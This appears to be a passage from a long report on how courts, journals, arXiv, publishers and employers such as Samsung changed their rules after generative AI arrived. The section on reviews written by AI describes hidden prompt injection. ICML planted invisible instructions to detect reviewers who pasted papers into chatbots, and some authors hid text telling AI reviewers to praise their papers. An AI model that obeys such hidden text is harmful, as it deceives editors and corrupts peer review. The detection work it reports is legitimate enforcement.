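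In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the accused faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. He suggested that police had altered or faked the footage from the officer's body camera and car camera to frame him (CANTECH Law, *That's not me, that's a deepfake!*, 2026). Justice Brock Jones accepted without proof that realistic deepfakes were widespread. He agreed that an honest witness could authenticate one by mistake, and warned that the hearing on authenticity must not become meaningless. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this video to incriminate the accused (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Head v. John Doe*, a 2026 civil case in British Columbia, the court likewise rejected a claim of AI manipulation after looking at the surrounding facts.

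In effect, these judges already required some evidence of fabrication before giving weight to an allegation of it, as the first step of the American draft Rule 901(c) would. Judging by the reported cases, people have so far gained little in Canadian courts by calling real evidence fake (the "liar's dividend"). They may gain more outside court, for example when a prosecutor drops a weak case rather than hire an expert, which no judgment would record.

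Canada's statute on electronic evidence predates deepfakes. Under the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. Amendments in 2000 also let courts presume that a document is sound if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator, told Mach that many deepfakes could meet that standard, since a phone stores a fake photograph as reliably as a real one. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Justice Nordheimer of Ontario's Court of Appeal wrote that some digital evidence might need an expert, because there were too many ways to make it look like something it was not.

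### Experts who use chatbots

Even when nobody disputes that an expert is responsible for the AI work in a report, it can be hard to find out how much of the reasoning the expert did. In a lawsuit over the deadly 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer to report on whether it had met its standard of care. The day before the other side was to question the engineer under oath in a deposition, 3M's side handed over 14,000 pages. The plaintiffs' lawyer scanned them with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found five pages headed "Citation Overlay" that had come from ChatGPT.

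During the deposition, the engineer produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history. One prompt asked the chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The plaintiffs called him as a witness themselves so that the jury would hear about his use of ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the report. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M.

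Nobody can say how much the chat history contributed to that verdict, and the percentage comes from the opposing lawyers. The prompt is more damaging than the amount of drafting, because an expert is supposed to reach a conclusion from the evidence and a request for 0% fault starts with the conclusion. Lawyers have long suspected hired experts of working backwards, but before chatbots an expert rarely put the instruction in writing.

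The court in that case never had to order disclosure, but a magistrate judge in federal court in Connecticut did so in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*. The plaintiff's expert, historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had used a program based on ChatGPT to narrow the defendants' documents to a set she could work with. The foundation argued that her prompts were outside the scope of discovery, the stage at which the parties must show each other relevant material. The magistrate judge ruled that an expert's methodology is open to examination and that choosing the documents was part of it. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

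The dispute is over whether a prompt is more like a draft or a method. Federal rules generally protect an expert's draft reports so that experts can revise freely, and a prompt asking for a clearer paragraph looks like part of a draft. A prompt used to choose which documents the expert will read is more like a method. If the program wrongly discards the most important letter, even a careful report may mislead, and the other side cannot detect the omission from the report alone. That is a good argument for disclosing the search prompts, but not necessarily the whole conversation.

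Opponents who lack an expert's chat history have tried to prove AI use with weaker evidence. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more em dashes. The court called this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive". Punctuation habits can also disappear with the next model. Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into generated text, should last longer. Google says it uses them in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would have them. But a watermark gives only a probability that a particular model wrote the words, and cannot show whether the expert agreed with them.

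New South Wales settled much of this in advance. Since 3 February 2025, a practice note of the state's Supreme Court has barred experts from drafting reports with generative AI unless the court gives permission. An expert who gets permission must identify which parts relied on AI and explain how in an annex that includes the prompts. Under that rule, the 3M expert would have had to disclose his request in the report itself or breach the practice note. The note also bans generative AI from affidavits and witness statements, which should contain a person's own knowledge.

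### Judges' own mistakes

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors from AI, after lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case with quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties and misquoted the law.

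Both judges explained themselves that October in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, Charles Grassley. Neals wrote that a law student working in his office had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each draft went out before the usual review. Neals then put his AI policy in writing, and Wingate required a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

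The causes resemble those in the lawyers' cases, with a junior drafting and a senior signing, but the consequences differ. Rule 11 does not cover a judge's own orders, so the parties had to rely on lawyers on either side to read the ruling closely. A party without a lawyer might not have caught the mistake.

The federal judiciary issued an interim AI policy on 31 July 2025, days after the withdrawals, though a task force had been working on it since earlier that year. The policy allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, warns them not to delegate decisions to it, and recommends that they check everything it produces. Each court sets its own detailed rules. Judges, like lawyers, are therefore expected to verify AI output, but enforcement is weaker for judges. California set a firmer rule for its state courts that year, requiring any court that lets staff use generative AI to adopt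 a policy by mid-December.

Judges can also make mistakes with AI-generated material when its use is disclosed. At an Arizona sentencing in May 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, played a video in which an AI likeness of him forgave his killer. His sister had written the words she thought he would have wanted. The judge was delighted with the video. PC Format's *Sędzia był zachwycony wideo z wygenerowaną przez AI zmarłą ofiarą napaści* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a court had overturned the judgment on fair-trial grounds. An authenticity test would not have helped, since everyone in the courtroom knew the video was artificial.

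### Guidance and binding rules

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence on 20 October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) describes its checklists for three situations. If a party openly relies on AI, as when an expert uses analytical software, the judge should ask whether the tool is reliable enough for the purpose. If a witness used AI to help write a statement, the judge should ask whether the witness can still answer for what it says. If a party denies or hides the use of AI, the judge should ask where the file came from, who has handled it since, and whether its metadata survives.

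Like the Mendones ruling, the guidance advises judges to ask for a file's history, which should remain useful. The ruling's visual analysis will become outdated soonest, and the guidance warns judges not to rely on visual inspection alone. The council also thinks courts may need no new powers, since a judge can hold a separate hearing on whether to exclude an item or admit it and give it less weight. A second document, released the same day, covers judges' own use of AI. Judges normally need not disclose that they used it, just as they don't disclose a law clerk's help, but courts should explain publicly which tools they have approved and how they supervise them.

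The National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts with research and training, publishes a similar aid called bench cards, which are short lists of questions for use during a hearing. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes a card with instructions to ask for metadata and any forensic checks, and to seek supporting files or expert testimony if the answers are incomplete. A task force of California's Judicial Council is writing its own guidance. The cards help judges who are already suspicious, but they don't give county courts the money for an expert.

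Louisiana went further with a statute, Act 250, in force since August 2025. Lawyers there must use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer can be sanctioned for offering evidence without disclosing that it was false or artificially manipulated, if the lawyer knew or should have known. Under the act, disputes about AI fabrication should be handled before trial. The duty to verify evidence resembles the duty to check citations, but checking a client's video is harder than looking up a case. The act's duty also falls on lawyers, while Heaton and colleagues thought AI-made evidence was mainly an issue where parties represent themselves, as in Mendones. They knew of no confirmed case in which a lawyer had knowingly submitted it.

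England's senior judges were the quickest. In December 2023 they issued guidance on AI to all judges in England and Wales, which mentioned deepfakes and reminded judges that courts had always had to handle forgeries. They have revised it since. It has not kept AI errors out of court, though. British judges counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 in which undisclosed or incorrect use of AI had affected the proceedings, according to Novinky.cz's *Soudní procesy v ohrožení?*

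| Measure | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: guidance to judges | December 2023 | 12 | No |
| Canada: first guidelines on courts' use of AI | September 2024 | 22 | No |
| New South Wales: practice note | February 2025 | 26 | Yes |
| US federal judiciary: interim policy on its own use | July 2025 | 32 | Mostly advice |
| Louisiana: Act 250 | August 2025 | 32 | Yes, for lawyers |
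| Canada: guidance on digital evidence | October 2026 | 47 | No |
| Ontario: civil rules on AI evidence | Not in force by early December 2026 | More than 48 | Yes, once adopted |

Guidance usually came sooner than binding rules, but not always. New South Wales and Louisiana had binding rules before the Canadian Judicial Council had advice on deepfakes. In New South Wales a court changed its own practice, and in Louisiana the legislature passed an act. Changing the American federal evidence rules requires the agreement of half a dozen bodies. The delay seems to depend more on how many bodies must agree than on whether the result is binding.

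Nobody has checked whether judges follow the guidance on AI, even in England, where it is three years old. How quickly courts issued it is therefore a poor measure of how quickly judges adapted. In the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), Martin Felsky, who advises the Canadian Judicial Council, described such documents as "more educational and aspirational than enforceable rules". The *Atlas* also found no mandatory AI training for anyone in Canada's criminal courts.

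Blakes expects Ontario's draft rule, which would be binding, to require parties to disclose evidence that AI generated wholly or partly, and to presume that evidence with undisclosed AI content is inadmissible. That would reverse the present position, in which judges admit almost anything and weigh it later. Parties would have a clear duty to disclose, and hiding AI use would carry a serious risk. But the presumption would apply only once someone had shown that the evidence contained AI content. A court like the one in Mendones, with four suspect exhibits and no means of testing them, would still not know whether to apply it.

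## How publishers changed their rules for authors and reviewers

The judges who wanted a deepfake rule had few cases to persuade sceptics with, but journal editors had some within weeks of ChatGPT's release, because some researchers listed the chatbot as a co-author. *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) described the first such papers that January and found that many scientists disapproved.

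The same month, *Nature* adopted two principles (reproduced in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023) for itself and Springer Nature's other journals. The journals would not accept a language model as an author, since an author has to answer for the work and a program can't. Researchers who used one had to say so in the paper. In the editorial announcing the principles, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*, the journal expected the models to improve quickly and doubted that watermarks would be foolproof. Both principles could still apply once the faults of the 2023 models were fixed, although the disclosure rule depended on authors being honest.

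The American journal *Science* went further on 26 January, banning all AI-generated text, figures and images. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, had earlier told Stokel-Walker that using AI text "without proper citation" could count as plagiarism. *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023), published in *Science*, equated breaking the new policy with plagiarism or altering images. Thousands of journals changed their policies in about a week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Recognising the problem and changing the rules took eight weeks in total.

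Thorp argued that *Science* publishes original work and that a chatbot doesn't produce any. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* compared the policies of several journals and found that only *Science* forbade AI text. The ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 *Science* began to allow AI as an aid to writing, provided that authors mentioned it in their cover letter and acknowledgements. EdCentral reported that they also had to give the tool, its version and the full prompt. Giving the full prompt is burdensome for anyone who edits through long conversations with a chatbot. The engineer in the 3M case had about 350 pages of such conversations. *Science* still banned AI images unless its editors gave permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*.

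By then nearly everyone had settled on *Nature*'s position. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, had said by March 2023 that authors could use the tools if they credited them, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023). The main body of medical editors took a similar position that year. The wording has also been stable. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) traced the policies of the four big societies that run computer science conferences and found one to four changes to each since early 2023, all minor.

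### Why disclosure is hard to enforce

Editors can enforce the rule against listing AI as an author by checking the author list. To enforce disclosure rules, they would have to identify authors who used AI without saying so, but the available detectors either miss much AI text or cannot tell permitted AI editing from AI drafting.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, measured how often authors comply with journals' AI policies. In January 2025, 3,556 of the 5,114 leading journals they examined required disclosure, 27 banned AI text, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement that the authors had used AI in writing. They found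 76, or one in a thousand.

Disclosure did become more common. About one paper in 10,000 had such a statement in early 2023, and about one in 230 did in the first three months of 2025. But He and Bu's estimate of actual use in those three months was about 40 times higher. AI use also grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Two thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy, and since about 70% of journals had one, a policy doesn't seem to have made authors much more likely to disclose. (This compares disclosures with journals, and some journals publish far more papers than others.)

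He and Bu were more hopeful, suggesting that the policies may be leading some researchers who use AI to declare it. They cautioned that they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A paper can take a year to appear, so some of the rules were probably too new to have had any effect. Their search covered the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for the declaration just before the references. The search may therefore have missed some declarations, though it would have had to miss the great majority to change the overall result.

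Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Some don't know the rule, and others can't tell whether asking a chatbot to fix their grammar counts. Many worry that reviewers will think less of the paper. That worry may be justified, since the admissions officers in the previous chapter on assessment marked down essays they suspected of being AI-written. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) adds that publishers treat disclosure as filling in a box, although authors find it hard to describe what they did and worry about how the description will look. Of 65 computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, mostly copied from one of the societies, and none of the society policies specified which details authors should include.

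### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Researchers can't rely on millions of authors to say honestly whether they used a chatbot, so they look at vocabulary instead. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) took their idea from studies that compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, contained each word. They then extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared that projection with the actual 2024 figure.

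In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Earlier sudden jumps involved words about the subject of the research, such as "ebola" in 2015 or "lockdown" during the pandemic, but the words that jumped in 2024 were almost all matters of style. It is hard to think of a discovery that would make thousands of authors start writing "underscores" in the way a new disease made them write "coronavirus".

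Each jump in a word's frequency gives a minimum for AI use. If 5.2 points more abstracts than expected contain "potential", AI was probably used in at least 5.2% of them. Combining many words raises the minimum, which Kobak and colleagues put at 13.5% for 2024. They got almost the same answer from 291 rare words as from ten common ones. The minimum was about 5% for abstracts from Britain and Australia, and 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan.

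That figure was always a floor, and a newer method shows how far below the truth it probably was. Let q be the share of abstracts that contain a word, h the share that would contain it if people had written everything, a the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it, and β the share of all abstracts that had AI help. Then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × a

and therefore

β = (q − h) / (a − h)

Researchers can observe q and estimate h from earlier years. They can't observe a, but it is at most 1, so β is at least (q − h) / (1 − h).

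*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of the word "these". The old trend predicts that 330 of every 1,000 abstracts from December 2025 would contain it, but 500 did. By the simple method, the difference of 170 means that AI touched at least 17% of abstracts. But some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have touched about 250, of which some 80 would have had it already and 170 gained it. That is the 25% that the last formula gives. Not every AI-assisted abstract contains "these", however, and if only 60% do, β is 0.17 / 0.27, or 63%.

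One word isn't enough to tell which of these is right, because a is unknown. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided this problem by using enough marker words that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, which puts a close to 1 and the minimum close to the real share. If the set is too large, almost every human text also contains one of the words, and the estimate becomes unstable. In simulations, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the true share. The researchers applied it to nearly 1.2 million biomedical papers.

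| Estimated share with AI help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% includes any paper that AI helped with, even if it only polished one paragraph, and the method cannot tell polishing from drafting. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections. Use was far higher in countries where English is not the main language than in countries where it is (72% against 37% in 2025), so much of it is probably translation and correction, which nearly all journals allow.

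The estimate also assumes that human writing would have continued along its 2018–2022 trend. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption becomes less reliable every year, because people may pick up chatbots' habits or avoid words that now suggest AI use. They thought both effects were small compared with direct editing. A survey by the publisher Wiley is consistent with that view, since over 70% of the researchers who responded in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing.

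If Holzwarth and colleagues are roughly right, well over 100 papers use AI for every one that discloses it. That ratio is several times what He and Bu calculated, though the two teams studied different collections of papers. If nine papers in ten have had AI help, readers learn almost nothing from the statement "we used ChatGPT". They would want to know what the authors used it for and whether they checked the result.

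### Reviews written by AI

Journals and conferences rely on other researchers, usually unpaid, to judge papers before publication, and a tired reviewer, like a tired author, may be tempted to let AI do the work. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a survey of researchers in which more than 60% objected to having AI generate the initial review, but 57% accepted it as an aid, for example to answer a reviewer's questions about the manuscript. An editor sees only the finished review and can't easily tell which way the reviewer used AI.

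The large AI conferences have the best data on AI use in peer review, because several of them publish their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. They compared the reviews' vocabulary with that of reviews they had generated with AI, so the estimate depends on the model and prompts they chose. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams who used this approach on the same computer science abstracts got 35% and 18%.

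In November 2025 Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, one of the three largest machine-learning conferences, and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but in independent tests its software rarely classified human writing as AI-generated. ICLR had not banned AI in reviewing, though its August 2025 rules required authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and made them responsible for the result.

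ICML, another of the three, tried a stricter system in 2026. Some reviewers could use AI for limited help, while others agreed not to use it at all. To catch anyone who broke that agreement, the organisers added an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, that told language models to include two particular phrases in the review. This method identified about 800 reviews, roughly 1% of the total. ICML then rejected nearly 500 papers with an author who had broken the agreement as a reviewer.

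This is the harshest enforcement of an AI rule in academic publishing so far, and it worked because breaking the rule left undeniable evidence. But it caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a chatbot and didn't read the output. Next year's reviewers will know about the trick, and models may learn to point out hidden instructions instead of following them. Some authors had also hidden text in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise the work, and the computer science societies have since added penalties for this to their policies.

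### Invented references in accepted papers

Proving that a cited paper doesn't exist is much easier than proving that AI wrote a passage, and the same is true of invented court cases. Journals also have peer reviewers, copy editors and large public databases, so scholarship should be one of the easier places to catch fake references.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on four sites. Three host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds mainly published biomedical articles. The team searched for each reference's title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of misprints or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August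 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science and law. They estimate a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

Made-up references rose most steeply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. By then every large publisher had rules holding authors responsible for AI output. Zhao and colleagues suggest the rise came late because it depended on newer tools that search the web and assemble a bibliography by themselves. Early release did reveal the fault, since scholars had known from early 2023 that ChatGPT made up references. But such references became common in the literature only when the tools were convenient enough for people to stop checking.

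Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests carelessness by many authors more than fraud by a few. Moderation and peer review caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared nearly 31,000 manuscripts rejected by moderators at arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, with those the moderators accepted. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected manuscripts, but 78.8% of all the invented references were in accepted ones. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review.

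Counts are much lower when researchers confirm each case by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and found about 300 with at least one invented reference, under 2%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study of 100 invented references in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, the third of the big machine-learning conferences. Two thirds were entirely made up, and the rest mixed real details with false ones. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) could confirm only 30 cases, but the number at the field's main American conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The Next Web reported a study that found a fake reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

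One in 277 is less than 0.4% of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with an unmatched reference had risen by at least two percentage points on every site. The strict counts leave out anything doubtful, so they are too low. Zhao's excess could include real sources that databases cover badly, if authors now cite more of them, although the team ran several checks and believes its figure is too low. Both approaches found a rise, which journals had not stopped by the time of the latest counts.

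It is also unclear what type of offence an invented reference is. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism, because the author credits someone, though for a work that doesn't exist. Fabrication normally means making up data, and citations usually aren't data, but they may be when they are the evidence, as in a literature review.

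### arXiv's four restrictions

arXiv has no peer reviewers. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a genuine piece of scholarship and then let it through. The site allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, Gault (2026) reported, and it tightened its rules four times in eleven months.

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced that from 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. These papers are the easiest to produce with a chatbot because they need no experiment. Since 21 January 2026, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, as a university email address is no longer enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Library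 Learning Space (2026) that the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what AI wrote. Invented references count as evidence, as do notes to the author that a chatbot left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, and the author can appeal. The announcement, quoted by 404 Media, also set a further condition on banned authors' later submissions. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026), in which some returning authors must submit peer-reviewed work, usually three papers, before the restriction ends. He called the ban a way of enforcing old standards consistently, which makes it similar to a judge applying Rule 11.

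Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Zhao and colleagues found that four in five invented references were getting past the moderators, which supports that doubt. Sigurðsson noted that screening tools take work to test and put into service, yet have a "short useful lifetime" because the models change and authors adapt, so in the terms used earlier, L is too long for such a small T.

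The fourth restriction avoids that problem. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each researcher submit only two papers per calendar month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. The Insider reported that the limit counts rejected papers, since they also take time, and applies only to the person who uploads the paper. arXiv calls the limit temporary.

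Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, which Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) presented as growth in spite of the limit. But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, compared with a trend of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little data to show whether the limit is slowing submissions. The limit may have less effect as people get used to it, because a group of five co-authors can still upload ten papers a month between them.

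### Magazines, bookshops and newspapers

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, had the same surge in submissions almost four years earlier. It pays for stories, and anyone can submit one for free. Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, dealt with a handful of plagiarised stories a month. In the first twenty days of February 2023, he received about 700 genuine submissions and 500 machine-written ones. He said that most of the new senders were not established writers and that many seemed to have followed online advice about making easy money. On 20 February he closed the magazine to submissions.

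Clarke reopened submissions three weeks later. He had found the commercial AI detectors too unreliable and too expensive. He had also rejected charging a fee or accepting only known authors, because either would shut out the newcomers a magazine needs. He built his own filter, which works more like a spam filter than an AI detector, and he doesn't publish what it looks for. It moves suspicious stories to the back of the queue, where a person still looks at them. If the filter is wrong, an honest writer waits longer, which is much less harmful than being falsely accused of cheating. Clarke has to keep adjusting the filter as the senders change their methods, and he can do so in an evening because nobody else has to approve it.

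Amazon had the same problem on a larger scale. Its Kindle Direct Publishing service lets anybody publish a book without an editor. By mid-February 2023 Reuters had found more than 200 e-books there that listed ChatGPT as an author, and nobody could count the books written with it that didn't list it. That August Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found several books on sale under her name that she had not written. Amazon at first resisted removing them.

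In September 2023 Amazon began to require publishers to tell it when a book contained AI-generated text, images or translations. They did not have to report AI that only helped them edit or brainstorm. Amazon didn't pass the answers on to customers, so honest publishers gained nothing by answering. Less than two weeks later Amazon limited each account to three new titles a day. That still allowed over a thousand books a year, more than any human author could write, so the limit can only have affected the most extreme accounts. Amazon said it had not seen a surge in new titles.

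A few bad articles did more damage to newsrooms than the volume of AI-written text. By January 2023 the technology news site CNET had published 77 articles written with an AI tool, and it had to correct 41 of them. In August that year the Associated Press told its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material and not to use AI to produce publishable text. Many newspapers adopted similar rules.

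On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list gave the invented books plausible plots and attributed them to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. It came in a supplement from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and not checked the titles. An edition of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same supplement. King Features, which had a rule against using AI in this way, stopped working with the writer.

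The writer broke an existing rule, and no one at the company or either newspaper looked up even one title, which would have taken a minute. Each relied on the one before to have checked. A newsroom's rules bind its staff, but newspapers fill many of their pages with outside material, which is how the invented books got in. The universities' supervised examinations and the Tenth Circuit's citation rule specify when somebody must check, but the reading list had no such required check.

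### Bans, disclosure duties and limits on volume

| Rule | Start | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI as an author | January 2023 | Ban | Still the standard |
| *Science*: no AI text | January 2023 | Ban | Dropped in November 2023 |
| *Science*: no AI images without permission | January 2023 | Ban | Outlasted the ban on text |
| Journals: declare AI use | January 2023 | Disclosure duty | Still spreading, seldom followed |
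| *Clarkesworld*: closed to submissions | February 2023 | Limit on volume | Replaced after three weeks by a filter |
| Amazon: declare AI content | September 2023 | Disclosure duty | Kept, but hidden from readers |
| Amazon: three new titles a day | September 2023 | Limit on volume | Amazon has kept a cap of some kind |
| arXiv: peer review first for some papers | October 2025 | Limit on volume | In force |
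| arXiv: one-year suspension | May 2026 | Penalty for unchecked AI output | In force |
| arXiv: two papers a month | October 2026 | Limit on volume | In force, called temporary |

The ban on AI text was the only one of these rules that required editors to tell whether AI had written a sentence, and *Science* dropped it within a year. The ban on listing AI as an author has lasted because anyone can see a breach and few authors want to break it. Journals have also kept their disclosure rules, at least formally, because keeping them takes no effort and authors face no penalty for ignoring them.

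Limits on volume can be enforced however capable the models become, because counting papers is as easy in 2026 as it was in 2023, though the number allowed may need to change. The limits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as a prolific researcher with three good papers in a month or a newcomer who knows nobody in the field to ask for an endorsement. Clarke refused to put such a burden on newcomers in 2023, when 500 machine-written stories led him to close his magazine to submissions, but arXiv accepted doing so in January 2026.

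## How employers changed their rules for staff and applicants

Employers can ban a program quickly because they own the computers and can dismiss staff who disobey. Several large companies did so within months of ChatGPT's release. Amazon warned its staff in January 2023 not to put confidential material into chatbots, and JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned ChatGPT soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2023). They worried more about what staff typed into the chatbot than about what it wrote, because OpenAI kept users' prompts on its own servers and could train later models on them.

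### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung Electronics at first barred ChatGPT, Dark Reading reported. Its chip division began to allow it in March 2023, and within about three weeks the company had found three leaks. One employee pasted in faulty source code from a program that handled factory measurements and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third transcribed a recording of a company meeting and asked for minutes, according to CIO Dive.

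Samsung first responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, enough for about 1,000 English letters or 340 Korean characters. The limit would have stopped anyone from pasting in a whole meeting transcript at once, but an employee could still have sent a long text in pieces, and a few lines of code can reveal a secret.

In April 2023 Samsung surveyed its staff, and 65% of respondents considered AI services such as ChatGPT a security risk (The Japan Times, 2023). On 1 May it sent a memo telling one of its biggest divisions to stop using ChatGPT and its rivals. The memo threatened to dismiss staff who broke the rule, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Samsung later described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

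Samsung released its own model, Gauss, that November and a better version a year later. Nam (2024), in *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees*, reported that more than 60% of software developers in the division that makes phones and appliances were using its coding assistant. The chip division had its own. But the month before the second release, a group of Samsung unions had written to the chairman, Lee Jae-yong, asking for "the world's best tools" and saying that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, would deal with the security risk. OpenAI had launched it in August 2023, less than four months after Samsung's memo, and promised not to train on customers' data.

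Some staff had already found a way round the ban. According to Dong-Ilbo's *삼성 30년만의 대변혁…“모든 업무에 외부 AI 도입한다* (2026), Gauss was unpopular inside the company, and employees who could not open a chatbot on their work computers moved material to their own phones, used AI there and moved the results back. This was riskier for Samsung than the use it had banned, because it had no record of what they copied.

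Samsung reversed course in 2026. During April and May, 2,500 employees tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company then ran security training, gave access only to people who had completed it, and wrote a policy for using the services, according to Money Today's *삼성전자 DX직원 '외부 AI' 쓴다…내달 공식 도입* (2026). Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reported that the phone and appliance division opened all three services to staff on 12 June. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a deal covering every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea. By then, the chip division, where the leaks had happened, was using Claude and preparing to add ChatGPT, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk*.

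The temporary ban lasted just over 37 months. Samsung learned about the danger within weeks, from an early model and apparently without serious damage, which is how OpenAI argues early release should work. But Samsung then tried for three years to build a substitute while a contract that answered its main objection was on sale. It changed its mind in the year its chairman told the group to transform itself with AI, and gave staff choice and faster work as its reasons.

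### Banks bought the model and kept the data

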